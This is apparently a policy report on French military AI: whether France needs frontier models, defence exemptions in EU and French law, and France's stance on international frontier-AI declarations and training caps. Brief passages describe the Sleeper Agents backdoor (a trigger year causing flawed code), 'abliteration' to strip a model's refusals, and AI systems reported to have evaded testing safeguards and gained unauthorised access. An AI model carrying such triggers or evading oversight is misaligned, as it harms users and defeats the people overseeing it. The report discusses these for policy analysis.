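The lag in getting the best model would have the largest relative effect on a well-run office network, making a short period of exposure several times longer. For a ship that receives new software once a year, the lag would lengthen exposure by about half. France could shorten that ship's exposure more by installing fixes every three months than by getting the best model immediately.

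In January 2009 the Conficker worm infected the French navy's internal network, and French media reported that Rafale fighters had stayed on the ground because crews couldn't load their flight plans. The navy had been slow to install a fix that Microsoft had released the previous October. Stronger models make such delays more dangerous, because an attacker can use them to compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the supplier fixed and attack anyone who hasn't updated.

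The calculation probably overstates France's disadvantage against its most likely opponents. The leading closed models are American, and the best open models are Chinese. If a Russian or Chinese unit used the best published Chinese model, France could download the same one. But China's government might get stronger models before their release, and Russia or China could steal American models or rent them covertly. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few.

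A freeze could help defenders if they had access to the best permitted model. They could use it to search their existing code and gradually repair most of the flaws it could find, without a stronger model arriving every few months and exposing more. New code would still bring new flaws, and attackers could improve their methods, but the defenders' task would be more manageable than it is while models keep improving.

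France's access would depend on where the limit was set. Under a freeze at today's level, developers of open models could legally catch up, perhaps within the six or seven months that Epoch AI estimates. The MIRI draft would forbid this, so France's temporary lag would become permanent. For French cyber forces, the prospect of a permanent lag is a better reason to oppose a low cap than any general need to be at the frontier.

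### Is today's adequate model enough?

French officials could object that these judgements will become outdated. A model that plans well today may be useless against an enemy whose AI agents plan, deceive and find flaws much faster. Rondepierre told the deputies that he assumes anything imaginable in AI will happen, and that potential adversaries may use it without asking the ethical questions that France does. On this view, France needs frontier models because it can't know which abilities will matter in 2030.

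The list of known uses is also biased, because AMIAD and the forces chose their projects with existing models in mind. This helps explain why those models are good enough for most of the projects. More capable models might design weapons, run an electronic-warfare campaign or do something nobody has planned. They could also help engineers write military software faster, which would benefit Arcadia even if the finished system contained only a modest model.

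The opposing view is that data, integration and production will matter more than having the best model. Ukraine made roughly two million drones in 2024, most with little or no AI on board, and a better language model wouldn't have replaced the factories that built them. A better model also can't recognise a submarine whose sound nobody has recorded, or read data that a contractor has locked inside its own system.

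France is comparatively well placed in these areas. RSIS notes that the country has a large defence industry, including Thales, Safran, Dassault and the missile maker MBDA. French policy on Arcadia also fits the integration view, since the army is putting much of its effort into field servers, common standards and access to data.

The integration view seems right about most uses for the next few years, with cyber the clear exception. After that, the uncertainty is large enough that a defence ministry would be foolish to give up stronger models unilaterally. But rivals' progress is a much weaker reason to oppose a freeze that applies to them too. Under such a freeze, France would have to judge whether it could detect cheating in time, and whether the models each country kept would leave France at a dangerous disadvantage.

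### Foreign models that France can download

Foreign open-weight models weaken the case for training large models in France. The ministry can copy and fine-tune them as it can Mistral's models, and it gets most of the ability without paying for the original training run. A downloaded foreign model can even count as sovereign AI if sovereignty means control over how the model is used, although France would still depend on foreign developers for newer models.

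In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an older Llama model from the American company Meta to answer military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to withdraw the copy.

On a machine with no outside connection, a Chinese model couldn't send French secrets to Beijing by itself. A hidden instruction in the weights is harder to rule out. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A military model could similarly behave well in tests and badly when its input contained a particular place name.

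A model can also be unreliable without deliberate sabotage. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found in 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 produced seriously flawed code in 19% of tests. The figure rose to 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase might be an accidental result of political training.

Another danger of published weights is that an enemy can practise attacks on them without stealing a copy. Fine-tuning on secret data would change the model, but attacks that work on one version often work on another. Published French models have this weakness too, so a model trained in France is safer in this respect only if France keeps its weights secret.

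These risks matter less when people can check the answer. If a Chinese model finds a flaw in a French program, an engineer can reproduce the flaw, so it doesn't matter who trained the model. The model might still miss or conceal flaws, so the ministry should also search with models from other countries. A commander who asks for a summary of 10,000 reports can't check it the same way, because reading them all would defeat the purpose. For that work the ministry has good reason to prefer Mistral, even if a foreign model scores higher.

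Downloadable models are a reasonable substitute for much of the training France might do itself. But France still has a stake in how a limit is written, because a global freeze would stop Mistral from training stronger models and foreign developers from publishing them.

The table applies the test to each use, assuming a freeze at today's level that binds every country.

| Use | Status in late 2026 | Likely model size | Need for the frontier | Effect of a freeze |
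|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and sensor software | Some equipment working; more in development | Millions of weights, or a few billion for robots that follow spoken orders | Very low | Almost none |
| Pendragon | In development; goal of operations in 2027 | Perhaps tens of billions, plus small models on each robot | Low | Robots may need more human help |
| Documents and staff work | In use | Tens of billions to about 1 trillion | Low | Errors fall more slowly |
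| Intelligence analysis | In use | About 1 billion for transcription; much larger for long investigations | Moderate | Present work continues; agents improve less |
| Arcadia | In trials; service from the end of 2027 at the earliest | Small detectors and a larger language model | Low to moderate | Starts service with a model at least a year old |
| Cyber defence | Mostly secret | Hundreds of billions or more for the best agents | High while attackers' models improve | Could help France if it can run the best permitted model |
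| Cyber attack | Secret | Hundreds of billions or more for the best agents | High | Fewer new exploits, for France and its opponents |

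## Defence exemptions already in European and French law

France could cite several laws that already leave military AI to national governments if it asked to keep its armed forces outside a limit on frontier AI. They include two articles of the EU treaties, the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention. In June 2026 France relied on one of these laws when it made defence AI an essential security interest. The exemptions cover weapons much more clearly than they cover the large general models that a training cap would restrict.

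### Security clauses in the EU treaties

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". It doesn't list the activities that fall outside EU law, and governments and the EU's Court of Justice have long disagreed about how much it excludes.

In a Slovenian soldier's case in 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU limits on working time could apply to some routine military duties, such as guarding a base in peacetime, but not to operations. France had argued that the limits should not apply to soldiers at all. Five months later the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found no conflict between French rules and the EU limits in a similar case. But it said it would set aside an EU rule that undermined the state's constitutional freedom to use its armed forces.

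Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is more specific. It gives each state two rights:

- to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests
- to take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests, if they concern the production of or trade in "arms, munitions and war material"

Measures taken under the second right must not harm competition in products that aren't meant for specifically military purposes. The right also applies only to products on a list that EU governments drew up in 1958, which includes missiles, fire-control equipment and military electronics. The list doesn't mention AI, but under a later EU directive on defence procurement, states should read it broadly as technology changes.

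The Court interprets Article 346 narrowly and expects a government to show why it needs the exception. In 2012 it considered a turntable that the Finnish armed forces had bought for electronic-warfare measurements without an EU-wide tender. Similar turntables had civilian uses. The Court said the exception could apply only if the product's own characteristics showed that it had been specially designed or substantially modified for military purposes.

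Under that test, a model fine-tuned to aim a gun could qualify as military equipment, but the general model it was built from probably could not, even if the same ministry had bought both.

### The AI Act's military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company. As Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) points out, a supplier that also sells such a system for police work must follow the Act for that use.

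The legislators explained the exclusion in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law. *Recital 24*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives two grounds for excluding defence. The first is Article 4(2). The second is that defence policy is subject to public international law, which the recital calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. A government that cited the exclusion as a reason to reject all international rules would therefore be ignoring the second ground.

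The recital also covers systems that change purpose. According to the copy published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, the Act doesn't apply when armed forces use a civilian system, with or without modification. If a police force adopts a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies to the police use.

The AI Act's military exclusion refers only to AI "systems", meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a targeting program. The Act's duties for AI trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP apply to general-purpose "models", which it defines separately. Other exclusions in the same article, such as the one for scientific research, mention both. The military exclusion therefore would not clearly exempt a company that trained a very large model solely for the French army. The company would probably be exempt anyway, because Article 2(3) also protects states' powers over national security.

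Verfassungsblog questions whether the exclusion is valid when private companies are involved. In a 2020 judgment on data retention, the Court held that governments could not use national security to escape EU law when they imposed duties on private firms. The AI Act does not make that distinction, but the EU treaties, as the Court interprets them, take precedence over the Act. A future judgment could therefore narrow the exclusion. This seems more likely for intelligence work that uses telephone companies' data than for software inside a missile.

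### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU signed it the same day. Parties to the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) already contained separate exemptions for security and defence. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all, and this exemption does not carry that condition. A third exemption covers most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

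Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) notes that the security exemption applies to any type of entity, so a private contractor can benefit from it too. The line between security and defence could matter for a system like Arcadia, which might help both intelligence officers and artillery commanders.

The convention's defence exemption is weak evidence of what governments wanted for AI. The European Commission (2025), proposing that the EU conclude the convention, attributed the exemption to the Council of Europe's Statute, the founding treaty that has kept national defence outside the organisation's work since 1949. France therefore didn't need to ask for the exemption, and another organisation could negotiate a treaty without it.

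Military AI is still subject to other laws even where both exemptions apply. France must follow the laws of war, which include a duty to review the legality of new weapons. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, as Verfassungsblog observes.

### The designation of 19 June 2026

Catherine Vautrin made defence AI an essential security interest while opening AMIAD's new building in Bruz. The programme for her visit, in the Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026), had not mentioned the decision and mostly concerned weapons and electronic warfare. AMIAD was due to demonstrate automated identification and firing for Pendragon, which will eventually have 75 drones and ground robots.

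The official communiqué from the Ministère des Armées gives military urgency as the first reason. The battlefield is changing quickly, and France wants to be ready for a possible high-intensity shock by 2030. The second is sovereignty. The ministry wants to control and protect defence AI throughout its life cycle, from algorithm design to deployment. It says it must control "the dependencies to which it consents" but doesn't promise complete independence, which leaves room for American chips.

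A third reason is that the ministry wants to buy the most advanced technology quickly and from suppliers it trusts. It says ordinary public procurement often makes this difficult. The new status lets it use exceptional procedures that EU law already allows, and Vautrin said some purchases could take weeks instead of months. She also expected the status to bring in start-ups sooner.

The US export ban on Anthropic's models may have influenced the timing. Three days earlier, Großwald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction* (2026) had described France's domestic intelligence service replacing its American software after the ban. The communiqué doesn't mention the ban, and the ministry may well have prepared the decision before the ban.

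The designation alone can't exempt every AI purchase. Under the European Commission's 2006 guidance, a state relying on Article 346 should identify the essential security interest, explain how the particular purchase is connected to it, and show why ordinary rules would not protect it. Vautrin's decision helps with the first step, but the ministry would still have to justify each contract if someone challenged it. The ministry does not appear to have published a decree or a list of contracts that will use the exceptional procedures.

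### A narrow definition and a broad comparison

The communiqué defines defence AI as AI "integrated into systems permitting the use or suppression of force". This clearly covers the aiming software on an anti-drone gun and the software that will control Pendragon's armed robots. "Suppression" is less clear. It might cover non-explosive attacks, such as jamming an enemy's radio or disabling a radar with a cyberattack.

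Arcadia is a borderline case, because it helps commanders choose targets but doesn't fire at them. The ministry's generative AI platform seems to be outside the definition, because the Ministère des Armées (2025) announced it as a tool for better staff work. A general model on a Mistral server isn't integrated into a weapon either, so the definition does not plainly cover it or the training that produced it.

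The same model could also count as defence AI in one use and not in another. If the ministry used one Mistral model to draft arms contracts and to help run Pendragon, only the work for Pendragon would clearly be defence AI in the June sense.

Vautrin went further, saying the decision was crucial for the armed forces' cybersecurity, intelligence, operations and preparation. Much of that work involves no weapon system. The National Assembly had also taken a broader view that spring, when it adopted *Amendement n°450* (Pouzyreff and Vignon, 2026) to the report annexed to the military spending bill. The amendment described AI as something to integrate throughout the forces, from data collection to decision support.

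Article 346 most likely explains the narrow definition. Because its exception covers only arms and related products, lawyers trying to use it had good reason to define defence AI as part of a weapon. The wording may therefore reflect the limits of EU procurement law more than what France would ask for in a treaty.

Vautrin's comparison is better evidence of ambition. She said the decision raised AI to the same level as deterrence, intelligence or cryptography. In France, deterrence means the nuclear force, and few subjects are harder for a foreign government to discuss with Paris. President Macron seemed to confirm that status in October by giving an entire defence council to AI, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*.

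But a status comparable to deterrence doesn't rule out treaty limits. In 1998 France ratified the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which restricts how it can develop weapons it is allowed to keep. A training cap would restrict the development of models in a similar way. By 1998, however, France had already carried out a final series of six tests, in 1995 and 1996, and planned to maintain its weapons with computer simulation. This suggests that France can accept a limit on its most important military technology once it believes it already has what it needs. There is no comparable treaty for intelligence, the second item in Vautrin's comparison.

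### One model, from civilian sale to weapon

Suppose a French company trains a general model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold for extra duties. It sells the model to banks and hospitals, then gives the armed forces a copy. The defence ministry fine-tunes the copy to recognise vehicles and puts it in a weapon. Later, a police force wants the same recognition software for its own drones.

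| Step | Duties under the AI Act | Other important rules |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing it will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Copyright and data protection |
| It sells the model to civilians | Document it, summarise its training data, test it, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights | Council of Europe convention, once in force for the EU |
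| The ministry obtains a copy | None for the ministry; the company's duties continue | Procurement law, unless France can justify using Article 346 |
| The ministry fine-tunes it for a weapon | None | Data protection may apply to personal data from private firms |
| The weapon enters service | None | Legal review of the weapon; the laws of war |
| Police adopt the software | The Act applies again, probably with its stricter rules for high-risk systems | Human rights and data protection law |

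Because the company trained one model and offered it to civilians, its testing and reporting duties in the first two rows continue even if the army becomes its largest buyer. Regulators would learn about the original training run, but they would have no right under the Act to inspect the weapon.

Fine-tuning would not normally make the ministry responsible for a new general-purpose model, even without the military exclusion. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a model usually takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model like Mistral Large 4, that would be about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 20,000 times the compute needed to fine-tune it on a billion tokens.

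Moving a model from civilian to military use also creates a gap in safety oversight. The company may have trained the model to refuse requests for help with violence and tested the civilian version's refusals. The ministry could remove those refusals during fine-tuning without repeating the tests for an EU regulator. AMIAD checks models for the ministry, but the Act doesn't require it to share the results.

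Information about flaws might not get from military to civilian users either. Suppose the weapon mistook a bus for a military lorry because of a flaw in the original model, which a hospital was also using. The developer would have to report a serious incident involving its civilian model, but France could cite Article 346 to withhold details of the military accident and might forbid the company to disclose them. Civilian users could then keep using a model with a flaw that the armed forces had already discovered.

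A model that the ministry trained from scratch on Asgard and used only in weapons would have no civilian customers, and Article 2(3)'s protection for state security powers would very probably keep it outside the Act. The 10²⁵ threshold is therefore unlikely to restrict Asgard as it restricts Mistral.

### France's part in securing the exemptions

The AI Act's military exclusion came from the European Commission, not from France, though France wanted wide freedom for security work. The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI left out military uses, and its first draft of the Act, in April 2021, excluded systems developed or used only for military purposes. EU governments later added an exclusion for national security.

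An earlier French government submission to the Commission's expert group described AI as a race for technological, economic and military power, and called the technology crucial to future operations. It cited an April 2019 speech by the armed forces minister. The government was therefore already considering military AI when it contributed to European policy, but the passage is not a request for an exemption.

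The EU Court of Justice's 2020 data retention judgment arose partly from a challenge to French rules by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group. France and several other governments argued that national security put such rules outside EU law, but the Court rejected the argument. According to Verfassungsblog, governments responded in 2021 by trying to add a broader exception to a proposed law on electronic privacy. They then secured almost the same wording in the AI Act.

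Verfassungsblog describes this as a campaign by member states and doesn't single out France. But in January 2025 Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, reported that France had led the governments seeking broad security exemptions, and that in November 2022 it had insisted on keeping the exclusion for security and defence. The report used records of closed meetings in the Council, where EU governments negotiate. France also chaired Council negotiations in the first half of 2022, though a government in the chair is supposed to look for compromise.

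There is less reason to credit France with the Council of Europe exemption, because the organisation's Statute already excluded defence and the European Commission negotiated for the EU.

France has therefore worked hard for freedom in police, intelligence and security matters, and it supported a military exclusion that few governments opposed. Given this record, French diplomats would probably ask for a defence exemption from a stronger AI treaty. It is much less clear whether they would reject a treaty without one, because they did not face that choice in the EU negotiations.

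### Why these exemptions would not excuse France from a treaty

Each exemption limits only the law that contains it. The AI Act doesn't regulate French weapons, so France doesn't breach it by deploying them. If France later ratified a treaty that capped the training of military AI, it would have a new duty to every other party. The United States and China never agreed to the AI Act's exclusions and would have no reason to accept them as an excuse for breaking the treaty.

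A state generally cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. France never joined the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains this rule, but the rule also binds states as custom. Within France, Article 55 of the Constitution ranks a ratified treaty above ordinary legislation, provided the other parties apply it too. A minister's designation ranks below legislation, so it could not override the treaty. The Constitution ranks above treaties in French courts, so a serious conflict between a treaty and the state's freedom to use its armed forces would have to be resolved before ratification.

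The Council of the EU describes two separate exemptions in the recitals of a firearms regulation. The UN Firearms Protocol excludes transfers between states, and other state transfers where applying it would prejudice national security. The EU regulation leaves Article 346 unaffected. Governments wrote an exception into the UN treaty because an EU exception could not have changed their duties under it.

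France has also accepted treaties that fully bind its armed forces, giving up anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Article 4(2) did not prevent this. If anything, by leaving national security to France, it lets France promise other countries to limit its own forces.

The division of powers between the EU and its member states could still produce a defence exemption without France having to demand one publicly. The EU already regulates civilian general-purpose models, so it would probably claim a role in negotiating a cap on them. France would keep its authority over the training of military AI. If the European Commission negotiated only the civilian part, the treaty would not cover the French armed forces unless France made a separate commitment.

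Copying existing exemptions into a training cap would protect France less than this suggests. EU exemptions depend mainly on how a finished system is used, but a training cap applies before the model is in use. An exemption for training done "exclusively" for military purposes would cover a secret training run on Asgard, but not Mistral's general training, because Mistral also sells to civilians. The June definition would be narrower still, since it would protect the aiming software in a weapon, which a cap near the frontier would hardly affect.

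France would need a wider exemption, one that covers civilian training, to keep getting stronger general models. Neither EU law nor the June designation clearly provides one, so French negotiators would have to argue for it on military grounds without a precedent.

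## What France has signed and declined on frontier AI

Nobody has yet asked France to argue for such an exemption, because none of the international texts on frontier AI that it has signed contains a binding limit. French diplomats have negotiated mostly voluntary commitments. The texts they accepted, avoided and wrote are still the most direct evidence of how France might respond to stronger commitments.

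### Voluntary tests and binding rules in 2023

In November 2023, at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, France joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The next day it joined a smaller arrangement for government agencies in ten countries and the EU to test new models before and after release. According to Out-Law News, Mistral was one of the companies that agreed to take part.

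Later that month France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding duties for general-purpose models out of the EU's AI Act. In a joint paper, they proposed codes of conduct and argued that the risks came from how AI was used, not from the technology itself. Developers would have had to publish "model cards" describing what each model could do and where it failed, but would have faced no fines at first.

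The two positions can be reconciled, because France was happy for officials to test models and for Mistral to cooperate as long as no regulator could punish the company. When EU negotiators agreed on binding duties in December 2023, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France held out until shortly before EU ambassadors approved the law on 2 February 2024, then voted for it. It has accepted binding rules on frontier models once, under pressure from its partners and after negotiators had eased some of the requirements.

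Defence had little to do with this dispute. The draft law had excluded military AI since 2021, AMIAD did not yet exist, and French officials argued mainly for giving European companies a chance to compete with American ones.

### The summits in Seoul and Paris

In May 2024, France and 26 other countries signed a ministerial statement with the EU at the second AI summit, in Seoul. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped "non-state actors", a term that covers terrorists but not armies, to make or use chemical or biological weapons. They also planned to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, which France was to host.

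The statement from France's AI summit in Paris in February 2025 called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and safe, but it set no thresholds and required nothing specific of French companies or ministries. More than 60 parties signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with "harder questions around national security", according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

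At the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, and France promoted a separate declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons. Earlier meetings in the series had focused on severe risks, but France made this one mostly about adoption and growth. France gave up nothing by signing the summit's statement, so its signature is weak evidence of its willingness to accept limits.

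### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

By September 2026, several Western leaders wanted to return to the subject of severe AI risks. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led the effort and published their joint text on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three demands and cites AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

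The signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. For the largest models, this would add little to EU law, which already requires developers to test them. It would add more for models below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Mistral Large 4 may be one of these, but it is unclear whether the signatories meant to include it, because they don't define "frontier".

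The second demand is that governments coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise. France was already doing some of this through the EU and the earlier summits.

The third demand goes furthest, asking UN members to look into founding a global body that would write common standards, make it possible to check compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". For example, if governments had agreed that one threshold was the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help, and evaluators found that a new model could do this, the body would convene governments to decide how to respond. The Call gives the body no power to stop the model and sets no voting rule or deadline.

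This falls far short of a capability halt, though it could lead to one. Governments meeting in such an emergency would already have a shared measure of the danger, which is one of the hardest things to agree on quickly.

Verification is the troublesome part for the French armed forces. The Call neither mentions military models nor exempts them. If AMIAD found that a model on Asgard had crossed a threshold, France would know before anyone else, and the Call leaves open whether France would have to tell the institution. But signing would only have committed France to exploring the idea, and it could still have asked for a defence exemption once negotiations began.

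### Did France sign?

France did not sign at the launch. The accompanying press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries, including German chancellor Friedrich Merz, Spanish prime minister Pedro Sánchez and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, but not Macron. By the next day, the Dutch government's version covered 21 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that France was still missing, along with the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India.

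France appears to have declined to be a founding signatory of the Call, although at least one later report counts it among the signatories. It may have joined since, because the organisers left the Call open for other leaders to endorse, but the French government does not appear to have announced an endorsement.

Paris also does not appear to have explained its absence. Two days after the launch, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that the minister for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. The article warned against treating a missing signature as opposition to the principle.

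Macron almost certainly knew about the initiative. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), describes an emerging alliance between the leaders of Canada, France and Norway. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told his Norwegian counterpart, Støre, within ten minutes that he would join. Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, a French archipelago off Newfoundland.

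Macron's government was meanwhile pursuing the issue separately at the UN. On 14 September, a French diplomatic source told reporters that the Security Council would probably meet on AI the following week, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). Journal du Net's *Le Conseil de sécurité de l'ONU devrait se réunir la semaine prochaine* (2026) described AI as a UN priority that France was promoting, despite continuing disagreements over regulation. The Council met on 23 September, two days after the launch of the Call.

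The choice of venue matters to France because it has a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council, whereas a new institution open to all UN members might give it no more power than Norway. None of the Council's five permanent members was on the Call's launch list. This might mean that these established nuclear powers were protecting their military AI, or that they preferred a body they could control. It might also be partly coincidence, since Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just said that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement himself during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

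France's other AI initiative that week makes it less likely that the country is generally reluctant to sign such texts. On 22 September it presented a roadmap for protecting children from AI-related harm, with Spain, Kenya and Australia as co-chairs. The Élysée's *Lancement de la feuille de route de la coalition pour les droits* (2026) reports support from 26 states and eight UN bodies. All three co-chairs had signed the September Call, so France was working on AI with signatories in the same city, but on an initiative it had helped to lead.

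### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Macron issued his own declaration on 9 November, seven weeks after the September Call. He brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. He said that AI involved real risks to "our collective security", Stanciuc reported. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

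The list of signatories varies by publication date. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil-society bodies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine states. It omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

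France was the only one of the six original states not on the September launch list. Macron had won over the two governments that led the earlier effort, but Germany, Spain and the European Commission were missing from both versions of the Paris list. The Élysée's text lists the September Call among the efforts that helped prepare for cooperation, which suggests that France had no strong objections to the Call.

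The Paris Call has three main commitments. The first is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It focuses on models that escape human control and on misuse, including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories will publish their "non-sensitive" findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository, which could hold test methods and results. France could therefore take part fully while keeping the results of a military test secret.

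The second commitment, on responsibility, requires developers to comply with rigorous safety standards under the oversight of "competent national authorities", with independent outside evaluation. In France, that oversight would probably involve INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI, which the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security helps to run. French security officials would then oversee the tests, whereas under the September Call's third demand an international institution might check their work.

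Developers also promise to build mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. This goes further than a switch for a public chatbot because it covers the training runs that a compute cap would restrict. But the developer still decides when to use the mechanism, and Mistral could not use it to shut down the copies of its models that the armed forces ministry runs on its own machines.

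The text is lenient on open models. Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including through "abliteration", which finds and suppresses the internal signal that makes a model refuse a request. They also want to preserve the benefits of publishing weights. The signatories don't say what should happen when a defence ministry removes refusals because it needs a model that will discuss weapons.

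The third commitment is to share information and set up early warning systems. Governments and companies will work towards classifying incidents in a common way and reporting serious ones promptly. They will also explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which is weaker than the institution in the September Call. Policymakers promise whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks.

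Neither text contains a compute cap or a clause on military AI, but they differ in other ways:

| Subject | September Call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluation | Common framework; developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate" |
| International body | UN members should explore creating one | Signatories explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
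| Capability thresholds | The body could convene states when a model crosses one | None |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers promise mechanisms for operations they control |
| Incident reports | Governments should share reports of serious incidents | Shared classification, timely reports and early warning |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments promise secure channels |
| Military AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

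The published Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas where the signatories want immediate results. The French and Dutch versions also list verification. France evidently did not object to the word, although nothing in the three commitments gives anyone a right to verify anything.

### CeSIA's criticism

The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit, said the Paris Call lacked teeth. In September 2025 CeSIA had helped launch a global appeal for governments to agree on "red lines", things AI must never do or be used for, with effective enforcement by the end of 2026. The Paris Call appeared less than two months before that deadline and set no red lines.

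The wording supports the criticism. A developer can decide that outside evaluation is inappropriate or disproportionate. Two companies could test their models the same way, find the same dangerous ability and make opposite decisions about release, and both would be complying. A signatory that broke its promises would face embarrassment but no penalty.

The French government does not appear to have replied publicly. The Paris Call did gain the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and of two governments that had stayed out of the September Call, Japan and the United Kingdom. Any later limit based on capabilities would also need shared test methods, since governments can't enforce a threshold they have no agreed way to measure. The Paris Call is therefore a plausible first step towards such limits, but it does not show that France wants them, because a government that hoped to avoid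 binding limits could have written much the same text.

### Investing faster

On 2 December, just over three weeks after the Paris Call, France hosted European leaders again to launch the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. The founding countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. According to the Élysée, EFAI will start with more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as Schwarz Digits, a German technology company, and the American chip maker AMD. It will publish its research openly and look for methods beyond today's large language models.

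The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of computing on AI chips each year for five years. That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If they were all comparable to an H100 and achieved 40% utilisation, a year's allocation would amount to:

100 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

EFAI would therefore have to devote more than eight months of computing to one model before it reached a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Since its chips will probably be spread over several countries and shared among many experiments, a cap at that level would hardly affect it. The MIRI draft sets a general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which EFAI could exceed with about two and a half days of computing. The draft's restrictions on research into better training methods could be even more damaging, because EFAI exists to find new methods.

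France thus has a large civilian project that a strict limit would hurt more than it would hurt Asgard. The press release justifies the project on the grounds of industrial competitiveness, scientific leadership, democratic resilience and technological sovereignty. The armed forces might eventually use the project's discoveries, but open publication would make them available to opponents too.

After the launch, Macron urged more public and private investment so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). Also on 2 December, the Élysée published a second declaration with a similar name to the November one, the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026). Macron evidently sees no contradiction between supervising the dangers of frontier AI and trying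 to build more of it, and there is none as long as supervision means tests, reports and shutdown switches. He would have to choose between the two if other governments proposed a cap low enough to stop European projects.

France's ambition for sovereign AI can't by itself explain why it held back. Finland, Germany and the Netherlands are also founding members of EFAI, and all three signed the September Call. Wanting sovereign AI did not stop them from asking for mandatory tests and exploring an international institution.

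### The 2027 presidential election

Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term, so a new president will decide what happens to his AI diplomacy from spring 2027. Euronews reported on 4 December that candidates broadly agreed on preparing France for the economic and social upheaval AI may cause, but argued over technological sovereignty and Europe's role. None of the leading candidates appears to have taken a clear position on an international cap.

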